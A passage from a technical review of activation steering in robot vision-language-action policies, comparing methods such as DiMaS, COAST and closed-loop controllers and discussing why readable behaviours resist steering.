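The length of the starting noise varies by about 13% for a small diffusion policy with 28 noise values, but by only 0.1% for Cosmos3-Edge, which starts its video from 506,880 values. Cosmos3-Edge was therefore trained on noise of almost exactly one length and didn't need to learn to handle any other. However, training on a narrow range doesn't always make a policy intolerant of lengths outside it. DreamZero-14B also generates video from noise, so the length of its training noise presumably varied little too.

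In the same figures, the band for Cosmos3-Edge looks very narrow when measured as a percentage, since a change of 5% seems small. But the natural variation is 0.1%, so a 5% change is about 50 standard deviations, far beyond anything in the model's training data.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the direction of the noise while keeping its length nearly constant:

z = √(1 − s²) · ε + s√N · d

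Here ε is fresh random noise, d is a direction of length 1 chosen by a small trained network, and s is the steering strength, from 0 to 1. At s = 0.6, the random part has a weight of 0.8. Because the two parts are nearly perpendicular, their combined length is about √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 times the usual length. Adding 0.6√N · d without reducing the weight of the random part would give √(1 + 0.6²), or about 1.17 times the usual length. DreamZero-14B could tolerate that, but Cosmos3-Edge could not. An earlier noise-steering method that doesn't control the length produced noise for Cosmos3-Edge at 0.003 times the usual length, and the robot never succeeded.

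Steering the video noise while keeping its length fixed raised average success by 26.2 points across ten combinations of model and task. The range of usable strengths may therefore look narrow partly because the steering method changes a signal's size when only its direction needs to change.

### Putting different ranges on one axis

Because raw strengths mean different things in different methods, ranges from different papers need a common unit before anyone can compare them. A first step would be to report the length of the edit relative to the length of the activation, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, at every layer where it is applied. But the noise experiments show that a small relative change can still be far outside what a network normally encounters. A more informative unit would be the natural variation along the direction of the edit:

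k = ‖h′ − h‖ / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the unedited activations along that direction, measured at the same layer and during the same phase of the task. The same multiplier can produce edits of different sizes in σ. For example, multiplying a feature with an average activation of 10 by 1.5 adds 5 on average, which is 2.5σ if the feature's standard deviation is 2 but only 0.5σ if it is 10.

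Edits of the same size can do different amounts of damage. Jin and colleagues edited layer 17 of π0.5's action expert along six kinds of direction, making each edit as large as the change from reducing an SAE feature to 60%.

| Direction of the edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| SAE feature | 77.0% |
| Principal component (a direction of large variation) | 79.5% |
| Single number in the activation | 83.0% |
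| Independent component (a statistically separate signal) | 84.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |
| Difference in means | 90.5% |

The difference-in-means direction, the standard choice for linear steering, did the least damage, about the same as a random direction. Here it separated key moments of a movement from the rest of the rollout, so the result may not hold for directions that represent speed or height. The principal component did more damage than the random direction, even though activations naturally vary a lot along it. Dividing by σ would therefore put edits on a common scale but not predict which ones are safe.

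The change in behaviour and the drop in success rate need common units too. Researchers could measure the first in standard deviations of the unsteered robot's behaviour and the second in percentage points. They would also have to apply the edit at comparable positions and for a comparable share of the rollout, since π0.5 can still complete a task under brief edits that would ruin it if applied throughout.

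For a single method, a simpler measure of the range's width is the largest usable edit divided by the smallest. This ratio does not depend on the length of the steering vector, because doubling the length halves the strengths at both edges of the range. For methods that multiply a feature by a factor, the size of the edit is the factor's distance from 1. With δ = 0.5 cm and ε = 5 points, feature 21 was usable at factors of 1.5 and 2, which are edits of 0.5 and 1 times its normal contribution, so its ratio is at least 2.

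## Why can a behaviour be readable inside a policy and still be hard to steer?

A probe can often read a robot's speed or target object from a policy's activations almost perfectly, yet editing those activations may barely change what the robot does. There are three main explanations: activations for fast and slow movements may differ in ways that a fixed shift can't change, small errors may grow while the policy refines noise into actions, and these errors may grow again as the robot moves.

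Researchers have directly tested only the first explanation, the shape of the data, and the results suggest that the choice of steering direction matters at least as much. The idea that errors grow during refinement is still a conjecture. That errors can grow as the robot moves follows from simple arithmetic, and there is some evidence of this in steered robots, but the same feedback that lets errors grow can also correct them.

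### Information that later layers don't use

Buurmeijer and colleagues define separate conditions for reading a feature and steering it, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function recovers it from the activations for every input. It is controllable if a single editing rule brings the robot's behaviour into a target range for every input.

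For example, suppose the first number in an activation is the robot's speed plus the brightness of the room, and the second is the brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the speed exactly, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). But if the fast and slow examples have the same average brightness, their means differ only in the first number, and the difference in means points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe direction would also change the brightness signal, which later layers may use for something else.

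Language models show the same difference between reading and steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests directions ranging from a probe that corrects for correlations, like the one above, to the plain difference in means. The best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for steering it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Directions closer to the difference in means steered better. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions that strongly affect later layers. Their median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but they steered much better. The ordinary probes apparently gained their extra accuracy from directions that have little effect on later layers.

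A network can also use a direction that is useless for correcting its errors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports this for medical language models. Erasing the direction that predicted their errors lowered performance by 3.6 points, so the models were using it, but adding a fixed vector didn't fix the errors. None of these language models refines noise or moves a robot, so a behaviour can be readable but hard to steer without either process.

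In robot policies, the clearest example is the written instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. Linear probes recovered the new target accurately, but the robots usually went for the old one:

| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
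| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The training data is the likely cause. Many robot datasets pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn which object to pick up from the scene alone. Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction's wording contributed little to the actions compared with the images. In such a policy, steering along a probe's direction for "target object" would probably have little effect, because the later layers that choose the movement hardly depend on that direction.

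The policies don't ignore language altogether. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share one scene. Grant and colleagues had concluded that π0.5 encodes its instructions without using them, because a classifier could distinguish types of instruction with 99.3% accuracy while behaviour hardly varied. On LIBERO-Object, for example, success was 77.4% with the right instruction and 77.0% with none. But their figures for LIBERO-Goal conflict, with 80% success without an instruction in one table and 0% in another. Their evidence therefore supports the conclusion only for scenes that allow one obvious task.

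A policy can complete a task without using an object's name, but every movement it outputs has some speed, so the signals that set that speed must reach the output. The idea that a policy encodes information without using it therefore can't fully explain why speed is hard to steer.

### Fast and slow activations have different shapes

Khayatan and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation and built a steering method, DiMaS, around it. They measured speed as the length of the hand movement in each predicted action:

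φ = √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations behind the slowest quarter of actions from those behind the fastest quarter. In SmolVLA's action expert, the classifier was almost 100% accurate at every layer during the later refinement steps. Even at the first step, it exceeded 93% in the deeper layers. In the backbone, it never exceeded 87%.

Some of that gap is expected because the expert's input is already close to the finished action by the later refinement steps, so its activations almost have to contain the speed. The backbone classifier also used only the last token's activation, although other tokens may carry relevant information. The high accuracy therefore shows that speed is easy to read from the expert's activations, but it doesn't show that the expert has a separate control for speed.

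The researchers tested whether a fixed shift could turn fast activations into slow ones by moving the fast set along the classifier's direction and plotting the result in two dimensions. The two sets had different shapes, and no shift made them coincide. Small shifts barely moved the fast activations, and large ones moved the whole set without changing its shape.

Two made-up clouds of points show how a nearly perfect classifier can coexist with a poor match. Suppose both numbers in each activation follow bell curves with these averages and standard deviations:

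| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Source | average 0, spread 1 | average 0, spread 3 |
| Target | average 4, spread 1 | average 0, spread 0.2 |

A classifier that splits the points at 2 on the first axis is about 98% accurate, because the boundary is two spreads from each average. Adding the difference in means, (4, 0), to every source point gives the right averages, but the spread on the second axis is still 3. Only about 11% of the shifted points fall within two target spreads of the target's average on that axis (between −0.4 and 0.4), compared with about 95% of real target points. For example, the source point (0.5, 3) becomes (4.5, 3), which is 15 target spreads from the target's average on the second axis.

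That mismatch matters only if the later layers use the second number. If they use it to help set the gripper's angle, for example, the robot may miss. A difference in shape therefore makes a fixed shift risky, but doesn't prove that it will fail.

### How DiMaS moves activations

DiMaS replaces the fixed shift with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. If the source points are 0 and 1 and the targets are 5 and 8, pairing 0 with 5 and 1 with 8 gives a total of 25 + 49 = 74. The other pairing gives 64 + 16 = 80, so the first pairing is optimal. In the cloud example, the best map adds 4 to the first number and divides the second by 15, which sends (0.5, 3) to (4.5, 0.2). Different points move by different amounts, so the cloud changes shape as well as position.

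To slow a robot down, DiMaS follows four steps whenever the action expert runs:

1. A gate, which is a linear classifier, checks whether the activation looks fast. If it already looks slow, DiMaS leaves it alone.
2. DiMaS finds the nearest fast activation in its stored examples.
3. It looks up the slow activation that the transport map assigns to that example.
4. It mixes this target with the original activation in the proportion set by α, up to full replacement at α = 1.

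The researchers edited only the second-to-last layer of the expert, at all ten refinement steps. Computing the maps for one suite, with about 3,500 examples per set, took 85 minutes. During a run, the edits added at most 6.2 milliseconds to each timestep of about 50 milliseconds.

On the three suites of shorter tasks, DiMaS changed speed in both directions in SmolVLA and π0.5 while largely preserving success. The linear methods and prompts such as "Do this slowly" often had no significant effect, and the versions meant to raise and lower a feature often moved it in the same direction. On the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, DiMaS at α = 0.5 significantly reduced average speed, but success fell from 96% to 90%. This six-point drop is modest, but it would exceed a five-point limit on lost success.

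In π0.5, success fell noticeably only when α exceeded 0.5, whereas SmolVLA got worse at lower values and its decline was less regular. Khayatan and colleagues link this difference partly to chunking, because SmolVLA replans at every timestep and moves less smoothly.

### Where DiMaS transfers and where it fails

A steering map is more useful if it works on tasks that weren't used to build it. The tests covered four levels of difficulty: new starting arrangements of a single task, new starting arrangements after learning from a whole suite of tasks, new tasks from the same suite, and tasks from a different suite.

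Learning from many tasks gave more consistent results than learning from one. Slowing π0.5 still worked on new tasks, and in a different suite the effect was significant on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial. On the more varied LIBERO-Goal, the effect was in the intended direction but missed the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.032). Speeding π0.5 up transferred less well. With maps from a different suite, the effect was indistinguishable from chance on LIBERO-Spatial (p = 0.494) and LIBERO-Goal (p = 0.567).

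Vertical movement was harder to steer than speed. DiMaS could reduce it on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial, but success fell more than it did with slowing down. On LIBERO-Object, the hand stayed too low to lift the object into the basket. Steering to increase vertical movement had a significant effect in only a few tests. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that lowering and slowing are easier because a robot does both naturally when it grasps or places something. The basket failure has a simpler explanation, because the task itself requires height and no steering method can change that.

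### Does matching the shape explain the success?

DiMaS works better than the linear methods it was compared with, but its results don't show that matching the distributions is the reason. The best evidence against that explanation is that full transport (α = 1) matches the target set most closely but harms task success the most, while the default (α = 0.5) matches it poorly. In the cloud example, the default moves (0.5, 3) to (2.5, 1.6), halfway between the original and the target. Only about 20% of points then fall within two target spreads on the second axis, and half of them remain on the source side of the classifier's boundary.

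Full replacement (α = 1) probably does damage because it discards the current activation, including details of where the robot and the objects are now, and substitutes one drawn from stored examples of other moments. Mixing keeps half of the original activation, so it may preserve enough of those details for the robot to finish the task. If so, part of DiMaS's advantage comes from replacing only part of the activation.

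The effect of steering also depends on the layer, in a way that the geometry of the activations doesn't predict. In π0.5, DiMaS worked best at layers 15 to 17. At layers 3 to 9, maps built to slow the robot made it faster. DiMaS had matched fast activations to slow ones at these layers too, but later layers reversed the effect.

The baselines also leave open whether a stronger linear shift would work in the action expert. The researchers tested the difference in means only in the backbone, where they applied it at every layer. The one linear method they tested in the action expert used a regression to move each activation just far enough to bring its predicted speed to a chosen value. They report that such small shifts leave the activations almost unchanged, so this method may have failed because it was too weak. Running a difference-in-means shift in the same expert layer at several strengths,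 with and without reshaping the cloud of activations, would settle the question.

Linear steering has also worked in π0.5, where Buurmeijer and colleagues used it to keep lifts within height limits. DiMaS's regression baseline is modelled on their method, but the two tests differed in behaviour, tasks and timing. The height limits applied only during carrying, while the DiMaS experiments steered throughout. The two results are compatible if linear edits work for some behaviours at some moments, and the height-limit result rules out the broader claim that linear edits can't control a flow-matching policy.

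### Taking the direction from the policy's own output

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers used OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs actions by regression, on a task of putting two mugs on two plates. The model's last layer feeds a small network, the action head, which produces a chunk of eight actions. The researchers saved 788 moments from 50 arrangements of the objects. At 404 of these moments, they ran 32 alternative chunks in the simulator to see what each would do to the mugs.

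An ordinary probe could read the mugs' current heights well (R² of about 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction), but its R² for their heights after a chunk of actions was only 0.64 for one mug and 0.62 for the other. A probe that combined the activation with a description of the planned actions raised these to 0.95 and 0.96. The activations therefore contained information about what an action would do, which depends on the situation. For example, moving the hand up lifts a mug only if the hand is holding it.

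The researchers then built a steering direction by multiplying two effects:

v = Jᵀλ

Here λ is the probe's estimate of how the quantity changes with the actions, and J describes how the action head's output changes with the activation. Multiplying them gives the direction in which a small edit to the activation should raise the quantity fastest. Both depend on the policy's state, so the direction has to be recomputed as the robot moves.

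They compared this with other directions, making all the edits the same size. The table shows the median effect, in millimetres, of raising the strength from −8 to 8. Positive numbers mean the quantity moved the intended way.

| Quantity to increase | Through the action head | Action-based probe alone | Ordinary probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the hand | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
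| Height of the white mug | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the hand to the second mug | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

Steering along the direction taken through the action head increased the quantity steadily at 138 of the 140 moments tested. This direction was almost identical to the best one found by trying edits in the simulator. Steering along the ordinary probe's direction often moved the quantity the wrong way, even though the probe could read the same kind of quantity well.

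This is the strongest evidence on why a readable behaviour can be hard to steer. The edits were still simple additions, without distribution matching, and they worked because their direction took account of how the policy turns activations into actions. The result also explains why an accurate probe can be useless for steering, since knowing where a mug is now doesn't tell you how to move it.

The test covers only one task, and the edit comes just before the action head, where changing an activation is close to changing the action itself. Finding the right direction several layers earlier, or through ten refinement steps, may be much harder. Jeong and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept, and their closed-loop results describe the robot's path, not its success rate.

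### Do errors grow while noise becomes an action?

OpenVLA-OFT produces its actions in one pass, but a flow-matching policy such as π0.5 refines them over M steps. An edit in the action expert can disturb each of these steps, and an error at one step may make the next error larger.

The size of this effect depends on the network's sensitivity, L. If two partly refined actions differ by some distance, the network's outputs for them differ by at most L times that distance. Suppose that steering also changes each output by at most δ. If e(m) is the error after m steps, the refinement rule gives:

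e(m+1) ≤ (1 + L/M) · e(m) + δ/M

The error starts at zero, because the steered and unsteered runs use the same noise. Applying the rule M times gives a bound on the error in the final action:

e(M) ≤ (δ/L) · ((1 + L/M)^M − 1) ≤ (δ/L) · (e^L − 1)

In the last expression, e is the constant 2.718. The table gives the bound as a multiple of δ.

| Sensitivity L | Bound with 10 steps | Bound for any number of steps |
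|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.0 δ | 1.0 δ |
| 1 | 1.6 δ | 1.7 δ |
| 3 | 4.3 δ | 6.4 δ |
| 5 | 11.3 δ | 29.5 δ |

With δ = 0.01 and L = 1, ten steps can produce an error of at most 0.016. With L = 5, the bound is 0.113, about seven times as large. So refinement could make a policy fragile, but only if L is large and the errors reinforce one another.

They may do the opposite. Suppose only one action is right for the current scene, and call it t. A perfectly trained flow-matching network then aims every update straight at t from wherever the current value is:

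a(m+1) = a(m) + (t − a(m)) / (M − m)

At the last step, M − m is 1, so the update lands exactly on t regardless of the earlier steps. If steering disturbs each output by δ, only the last error remains, divided by M. With ten steps, the final error is 0.1δ. Real policies follow this pattern less exactly, because several actions may be acceptable and training is imperfect. But this case shows that refinement can also erase disturbances, including deliberate ones.

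Which of these happens in practice is unknown. Khayatan and colleagues did not measure L, and their results don't isolate errors from refinement. Jiang and colleagues came closer by changing the instruction and converting intermediate activations into predicted actions. The predictions generally moved further from the originals at later refinement steps. This doesn't show that the network amplified the difference, because the changed instruction affected every step and the difference would build up even without amplification.

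Other evidence suggests that refinement isn't the main problem. Under DiMaS, π0.5 still completed its tasks when edited at all ten refinement steps, and image generators that also refine noise tolerate strong steering. OpenVLA has no refinement steps, yet its success rate collapses under strong fixed edits. A direct test would apply edits of equal size at one refinement step at a time and measure how much of each edit remains in the finished action.

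### Do errors grow as the robot moves?

Suppose a steering edit adds an unwanted 0.5 mm to every movement. If nothing corrects it, the hand is 5 cm off course after 100 steps, enough to miss a mug.

Now suppose the policy sees the offset and removes a tenth of it at each step. The offset e then follows:

e(t+1) = 0.9 · e(t) + 0.5 mm

The error stops growing at 0.5/0.1 = 5 mm, where the correction equals the new error. But if the offset makes the images unfamiliar and each step adds 2% to the existing error instead of correcting it, the error becomes far larger than it would under steady drift.

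| Response to the existing offset | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 10% at each step | 3.3 mm | 5.0 mm |
| Leaves it alone | 5.0 mm | 50 mm |
| Adds 2% at each step | 5.5 mm | 156 mm |

The three cases look similar after ten steps, so a short test may not reveal which one applies.

A well-known result on imitation learning makes the same point about mistakes. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied a policy that copies a demonstrator and makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the demonstrator would encounter. If each wrong step costs 1, the extra cost over T steps is at most:

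εT²

The square arises because an early mistake can take the robot into a state the demonstrations don't cover, and every later step may then be wrong too. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 wrong steps for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200. If the policy can always recover within u steps, a mistake adds at most u wrong steps, and the bound falls to about uεT. With u = 5, the bound is 0.5 wrong steps for the shorter task and 1 for the longer one.

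A steering edit can raise ε and can also raise u by making recovery harder. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often a steered robot will fail, but it explains why an edit that is harmless in a short task may make a long one fail.

Feedback can also counteract the steering itself, because a policy can't distinguish an accidental offset from one that its user wants. If someone steers the hand upwards by 0.5 mm per step to raise it by 5 cm, and the policy removes a tenth of the offset each time, the hand will level off at 5 mm. A policy that corrects itself well may therefore resist steering, though poor correction may let the side effects of steering grow.

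Jeong and colleagues provide some evidence that intended effects accumulate. They reapplied their edit each time OpenVLA-OFT planned a new chunk, six times over 2.4 seconds. The hand ended 20 cm from the white mug with a strength of −16, 11.8 cm away without steering, and 9 cm away with a strength of 16. Over a single chunk, raising the strength from −8 to 8 had changed this distance by a median of 8.9 mm. Doubling that for the wider range and multiplying by six gives 10.7 cm, close to the 11 cm difference they observed. This suggests the policy did little to cancel the push during those 2.4 seconds. But the closed-loop figures come from one episode, so the agreement may be partly luck.

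The evidence that failures accumulate over a rollout is mixed. Removing features from π0.5 for a whole rollout did more harm than removing them for part of one, as accumulation would predict. But in GR00T, Grant and colleagues found that removing features only at the start did almost as much harm as removing them throughout, which fits an early commitment to a wrong path better than steady drift. They also reported that editing π0.5 at the first timestep alone caused complete failure, but another of their tables shows almost no effect from editing at that timestep. Both results come from experiments whose hooks exaggerated the damage.

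The wider suggestion that policies trained only on demonstrations are fragile because they can't correct their mistakes is untested. Testing it would require applying the same edits to two versions of one policy, one trained to recover from mistakes and one not.

### Can a single forward pass represent speed?

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives a more basic reason why speed should resist steering. It separates properties of a moment, such as height, from properties that unfold over time, such as speed and acceleration. OpenVLA processes each observation independently, so the paper argues that it can't compute speed in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). If so, steering along a direction that correlates with speed won't necessarily change the speed.

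The argument is right about the robot's actual speed, because OpenVLA receives one image and no measurements from the arm, and a single image usually doesn't show how fast something is moving. But the policy's output includes the distance the hand should travel before the next timestep, and at a fixed control rate that distance sets the commanded speed. At 20 actions per second, a movement of 5 mm is a command to travel at 10 cm per second. The policy must produce that number in a single forward pass. Policies that output chunks of actions also specify how the hand should speed up or slow down, through the differences between successive actions.

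DiMaS's near-perfect classifiers read this commanded speed, so they don't contradict the claim about actual speed. DiMaS also slowed both SmolVLA and π0.5 by editing one layer during each pass, with no memory of earlier movements. So, at least in those policies, controlling speed doesn't require a network that can measure it.

For OpenVLA, the paper uses the claim as motivation but doesn't test it separately. The steering results are consistent with the claim but have another explanation. Averaged over four LIBERO suites, steering for speed at a fixed strength of 10 left the hand's speed almost unchanged (14.1 cm per second, versus 14.2 without steering), while success fell from 71.4% to 57.9%. At a strength of 20, the robot slowed to 12.3 cm per second and almost always failed. But the researchers had selected neurons by their similarity to direction words such as "up" and "left", not to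 "fast". Such neurons might fail to control speed even in a network that represents it clearly. Steering at a strength of 10 didn't raise the hand's average height either, although a single image can show height.

In the four policies that Buurmeijer and colleagues probed, including OpenVLA, a single pass through the backbone contained information about both the hand's position and its next movement, but the position was easier to read. Editing one pass can therefore slow the hand, but holding it at a measured speed requires comparing its position at two or more moments.

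## Can feedback and better-shaped interventions make steering reliable?

Newer steering methods can raise a robot policy's success rate by 10 to 40 percentage points, mostly on tasks that it often fails. There is less evidence that they can change how a robot moves without making it fail. The clearest evidence that they can comes from a small policy for flying quadrotors, where a trained controller adjusts the edit at every step. On large policies, feedback has sometimes protected task success only because it left the robot's behaviour almost unchanged.

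### Scaling directions instead of adding one

Linear steering adds a vector to each activation. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* instead multiplies the activation by a matrix that weakens some directions more than others. The method aims to raise task success, so it starts from a few successful and failed rollouts of the same task. The researchers record activations at one layer, average them over the action positions, and compute a matrix called a conceptor for each set:

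C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary along each direction, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Here α is not a steering strength but a setting called the aperture. Along a principal direction with variance λ, the conceptor multiplies an activation by:

μ = λ / (λ + α⁻²)

Directions with high variance pass through almost unchanged, while those with low variance shrink towards zero. The next step combines the two conceptors into "success and not failure", using these rules:

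not C = I − C

A and B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

The result, C_steer, goes into a gate M that multiplies each activation h:

M = (1 − β)I + βC_steer

h′ = Mh

The steering strength is β. A value of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a value of 1 applies the full conceptor. The table shows the calculation for two directions with α = 1 and β = 0.1, assuming that each is a principal direction of both sets.

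| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in successful rollouts | 9 | 1 |
| Variance in failed rollouts | 1 | 9 |
| Success conceptor | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Failure conceptor | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Not failure | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Success and not failure | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gate | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A value of 10 becomes about 9.5 along the first direction and 9.1 along the second, so the gate keeps slightly more of the direction along which successes vary more. It never amplifies a direction, and the edit can't be longer than β times the activation's length, which is a tenth of that length at β = 0.1.

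COAST subtracts each set's average before computing R, so its conceptors depend only on the variation within each set. Difference-in-means steering instead uses the difference between the two averages.

The researchers tested COAST on LIBERO-10, on simulated tabletop tasks from MetaWorld, and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens whose layouts and objects change between rollouts. They compared it with adding a difference-in-means vector, adding a direction built from SAE features, and fine-tuning the policy on its own few successful rollouts. The table shows changes in success rate in percentage points. The COAST results are from the better of two versions, one with a single gate and one with a separate gate for each refinement step.

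| Policy and tasks | Unsteered success | Linear addition | SAE direction | Fine-tuning | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | +4 | +17 | −3 | +37 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 62% | +10 | +15 | −3 | +23 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | +10 | +8 | −16 | +25 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71% | 0 | +8 | +5 | +11 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | +2 | +9 | −9 | +15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | +3 | +10 | −9 | +16 |
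| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | +4 | +10 | not tested | +14 |

COAST did best in every row, and it worked on a policy with discrete output (π0-FAST) as well as on policies that refine noise. On Diffusion Policy, it raised success from 32% to 46%, only four percentage points more than the SAE direction achieved. On a real arm, COAST raised π0.5's success by an average of about 40 percentage points across three tasks, with 15 trials each.

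### Early checkpoints and few rollouts

COAST's largest gains come from policies that had not finished training. A fully trained π0.5 seldom fails on LIBERO or MetaWorld, so the experiments used versions saved after 2,000 and 5,000 of 30,000 training steps. More training would have fixed most of the failures in these early versions. The RoboCasa policies were fully trained, so their gains of 14 to 16 points better indicate what COAST can add to a finished policy.

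The number of test rollouts is also in doubt. The paper describes using 15 rollouts per task to fit the conceptors and 30 separate ones to test them. But π0.5's unsteered success rates on LIBERO-10 match the share of successes in the fitting rollouts, and all 30 of its steered rates there are multiples of 1/15. If each rate came from 30 rollouts, about half should be odd multiples of 1/30. With only 15 rollouts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, although averaging over ten tasks reduces this error.

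Choosing the best setting can inflate the results further. According to one passage, the researchers chose each task's settings on the fitting rollouts, but another describes the MetaWorld rates as the best of a sweep. That sweep covered nine settings for each version of COAST on π0.5. If all nine had a true success rate of 57% and each ran 30 times, the best would score about 70% on average, 13 points above its true rate, by chance.

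The averages in the text also differ from those in the main table. For π0.5 on MetaWorld, the text reports a rise from 57% to 82% across 26 tasks, while the table reports a rise from 69% to 94% across only ten. The gain is 25 points in both cases. A table on transfer between tasks lists an impossible gain of 80 points on a task that π0.5 already completed 60% of the time. The source and target tasks may have been swapped.

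A control experiment suggests that chance doesn't explain all of COAST's gains. It used gates that scaled activations by the same factors as COAST's but along random directions. For GR00T on RoboCasa, COAST's single gate raised success by 16 points, while the random gates lowered it by 2. For π0.5 on the 26 MetaWorld tasks, the changes were +22 and −3 points. The choice of directions therefore matters, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

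COAST also has a limited range of usable strengths. A strength (β) of 0.1 or 0.3 worked best in over 90% of cases, and the researchers dropped 0.5 from their recommended settings because it hurt performance on all three sets of tasks.

### Letting a controller set the strength

A fixed edit is just as strong when the robot crosses empty space as when it slides a mug into a microwave. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes CTRL-STEER, which adjusts the strength at every timestep. It overrides ten neurons associated with direction words, much as Häon and colleagues did, but a controller chooses the value. The controller compares the robot's measured height or speed, c(t), with a target c*:

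e(t) = c* − c(t)

α(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I Σ e(j) + K_D (e(t) − e(t−1))

Here α(t) is the value given to all ten neurons, limited to between 0 and 20. PID steering in language models uses the same three terms, but its error comes from successive layers instead of the robot's motion. The integral term can help when a policy keeps correcting the offset that steering causes.

The researchers also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, starting from the PID controller's outputs. It can set each neuron separately, and its reward combines the desired behaviour with task success:

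r(t) = r_steer(t) + λ · r_task

This controller needs separate training for each task. Its inputs are the ten neurons' activations, their latest changes, its own previous output and the fraction of the rollout completed. It never receives the height or speed error directly.

The aim was to raise OpenVLA's height or speed. The table averages the results over the four LIBERO suites, with 20 rollouts per task.

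| Steering | Success, height test | Average height | Success, speed test | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed value of 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Feedback prevented the collapse, but the hand moved no higher or faster than it did without steering, which is a failure by the definition of a usable range. The learned controller's higher success rate doesn't show that it steered well either, because its reward included completing the task. It could earn that reward by stopping steering whenever steering interfered with the task.

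The PID controller seems unlikely to have been too weak. If the hand moves at 14 cm per second and the paper's target is 30, the error is 16. With the paper's gain of K_P = 4, the proportional term alone is 64, so the controller would hold the neurons at the upper limit of 20, the value that made almost every rollout fail.

In metres per second, the same error is 0.16. The first term is 0.64, and the second is 1.6 if it covers 20 timesteps, for a total of about 2.2. Even a fixed value of 5 had little effect on speed or success. The paper reports speeds in centimetres per second and doesn't specify the controller's unit, but the results fit metres better.

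More of the intended change survived on BridgeData V2, where OpenVLA did simulated pick-and-place tasks:

| Steering | Average speed | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% |
| Fixed value of 20 | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

The learned controller kept about half of the fixed edit's speed increase without lowering success. This is what feedback should achieve, although the paper gives no error margins for these figures.

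The researchers also steered height in a second model, X-VLA, on LIBERO-Goal. Success was 59% without steering, 25% with a fixed value of 20 and 60% with either controller. They measured height mainly by the "area above threshold", which is the sum of how far the hand is above a set height over the whole rollout. The learned controller raised this area from 162 to 400, but the hand's average height fell from 1.041 m to 1.037 m.

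The two measures can disagree because a slower rollout has a larger area even if the hand goes no higher. The fixed edit had the largest area (627) but the lowest average height (1.020 m), probably because its many failed rollouts ran until the time limit. The height results on BridgeData V2 also use area, so the speed results there are easier to trust.

### Learned feedback on flying robots

Feedback worked much better in Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*. They steered a small policy that flies quadrotors to their goals while avoiding obstacles and one another. Each robot runs its own copy. The researchers trained an SAE on one layer of the policy, picked the features that correlated most with the behaviour they wanted, and trained a steering network to edit those features at every step:

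z′ = m · z + c

Here z is a feature's activation, m is a factor between 0.5 and 10, and c is an offset between −0.1 and 0.1. The steering network sets m and c for each feature based on the current situation, including the positions of nearby robots when relevant. Like CTRL-STEER's learned controller, it is trained with reinforcement learning, with a separate network for each behaviour.

In simulation, eight quadrotors had to follow a given speed profile, hold a square formation in groups of four, or avoid surveillance cameras. The table gives averages over 1,000 environments per behaviour, with the share of collision-free episodes in brackets.

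| Measure (lower is better) | Unsteered | Offset c only | Factor m and offset c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity error, m/s | 0.322 (99.0%) | 0.129 (80.6%) | 0.085 (98.7%) |
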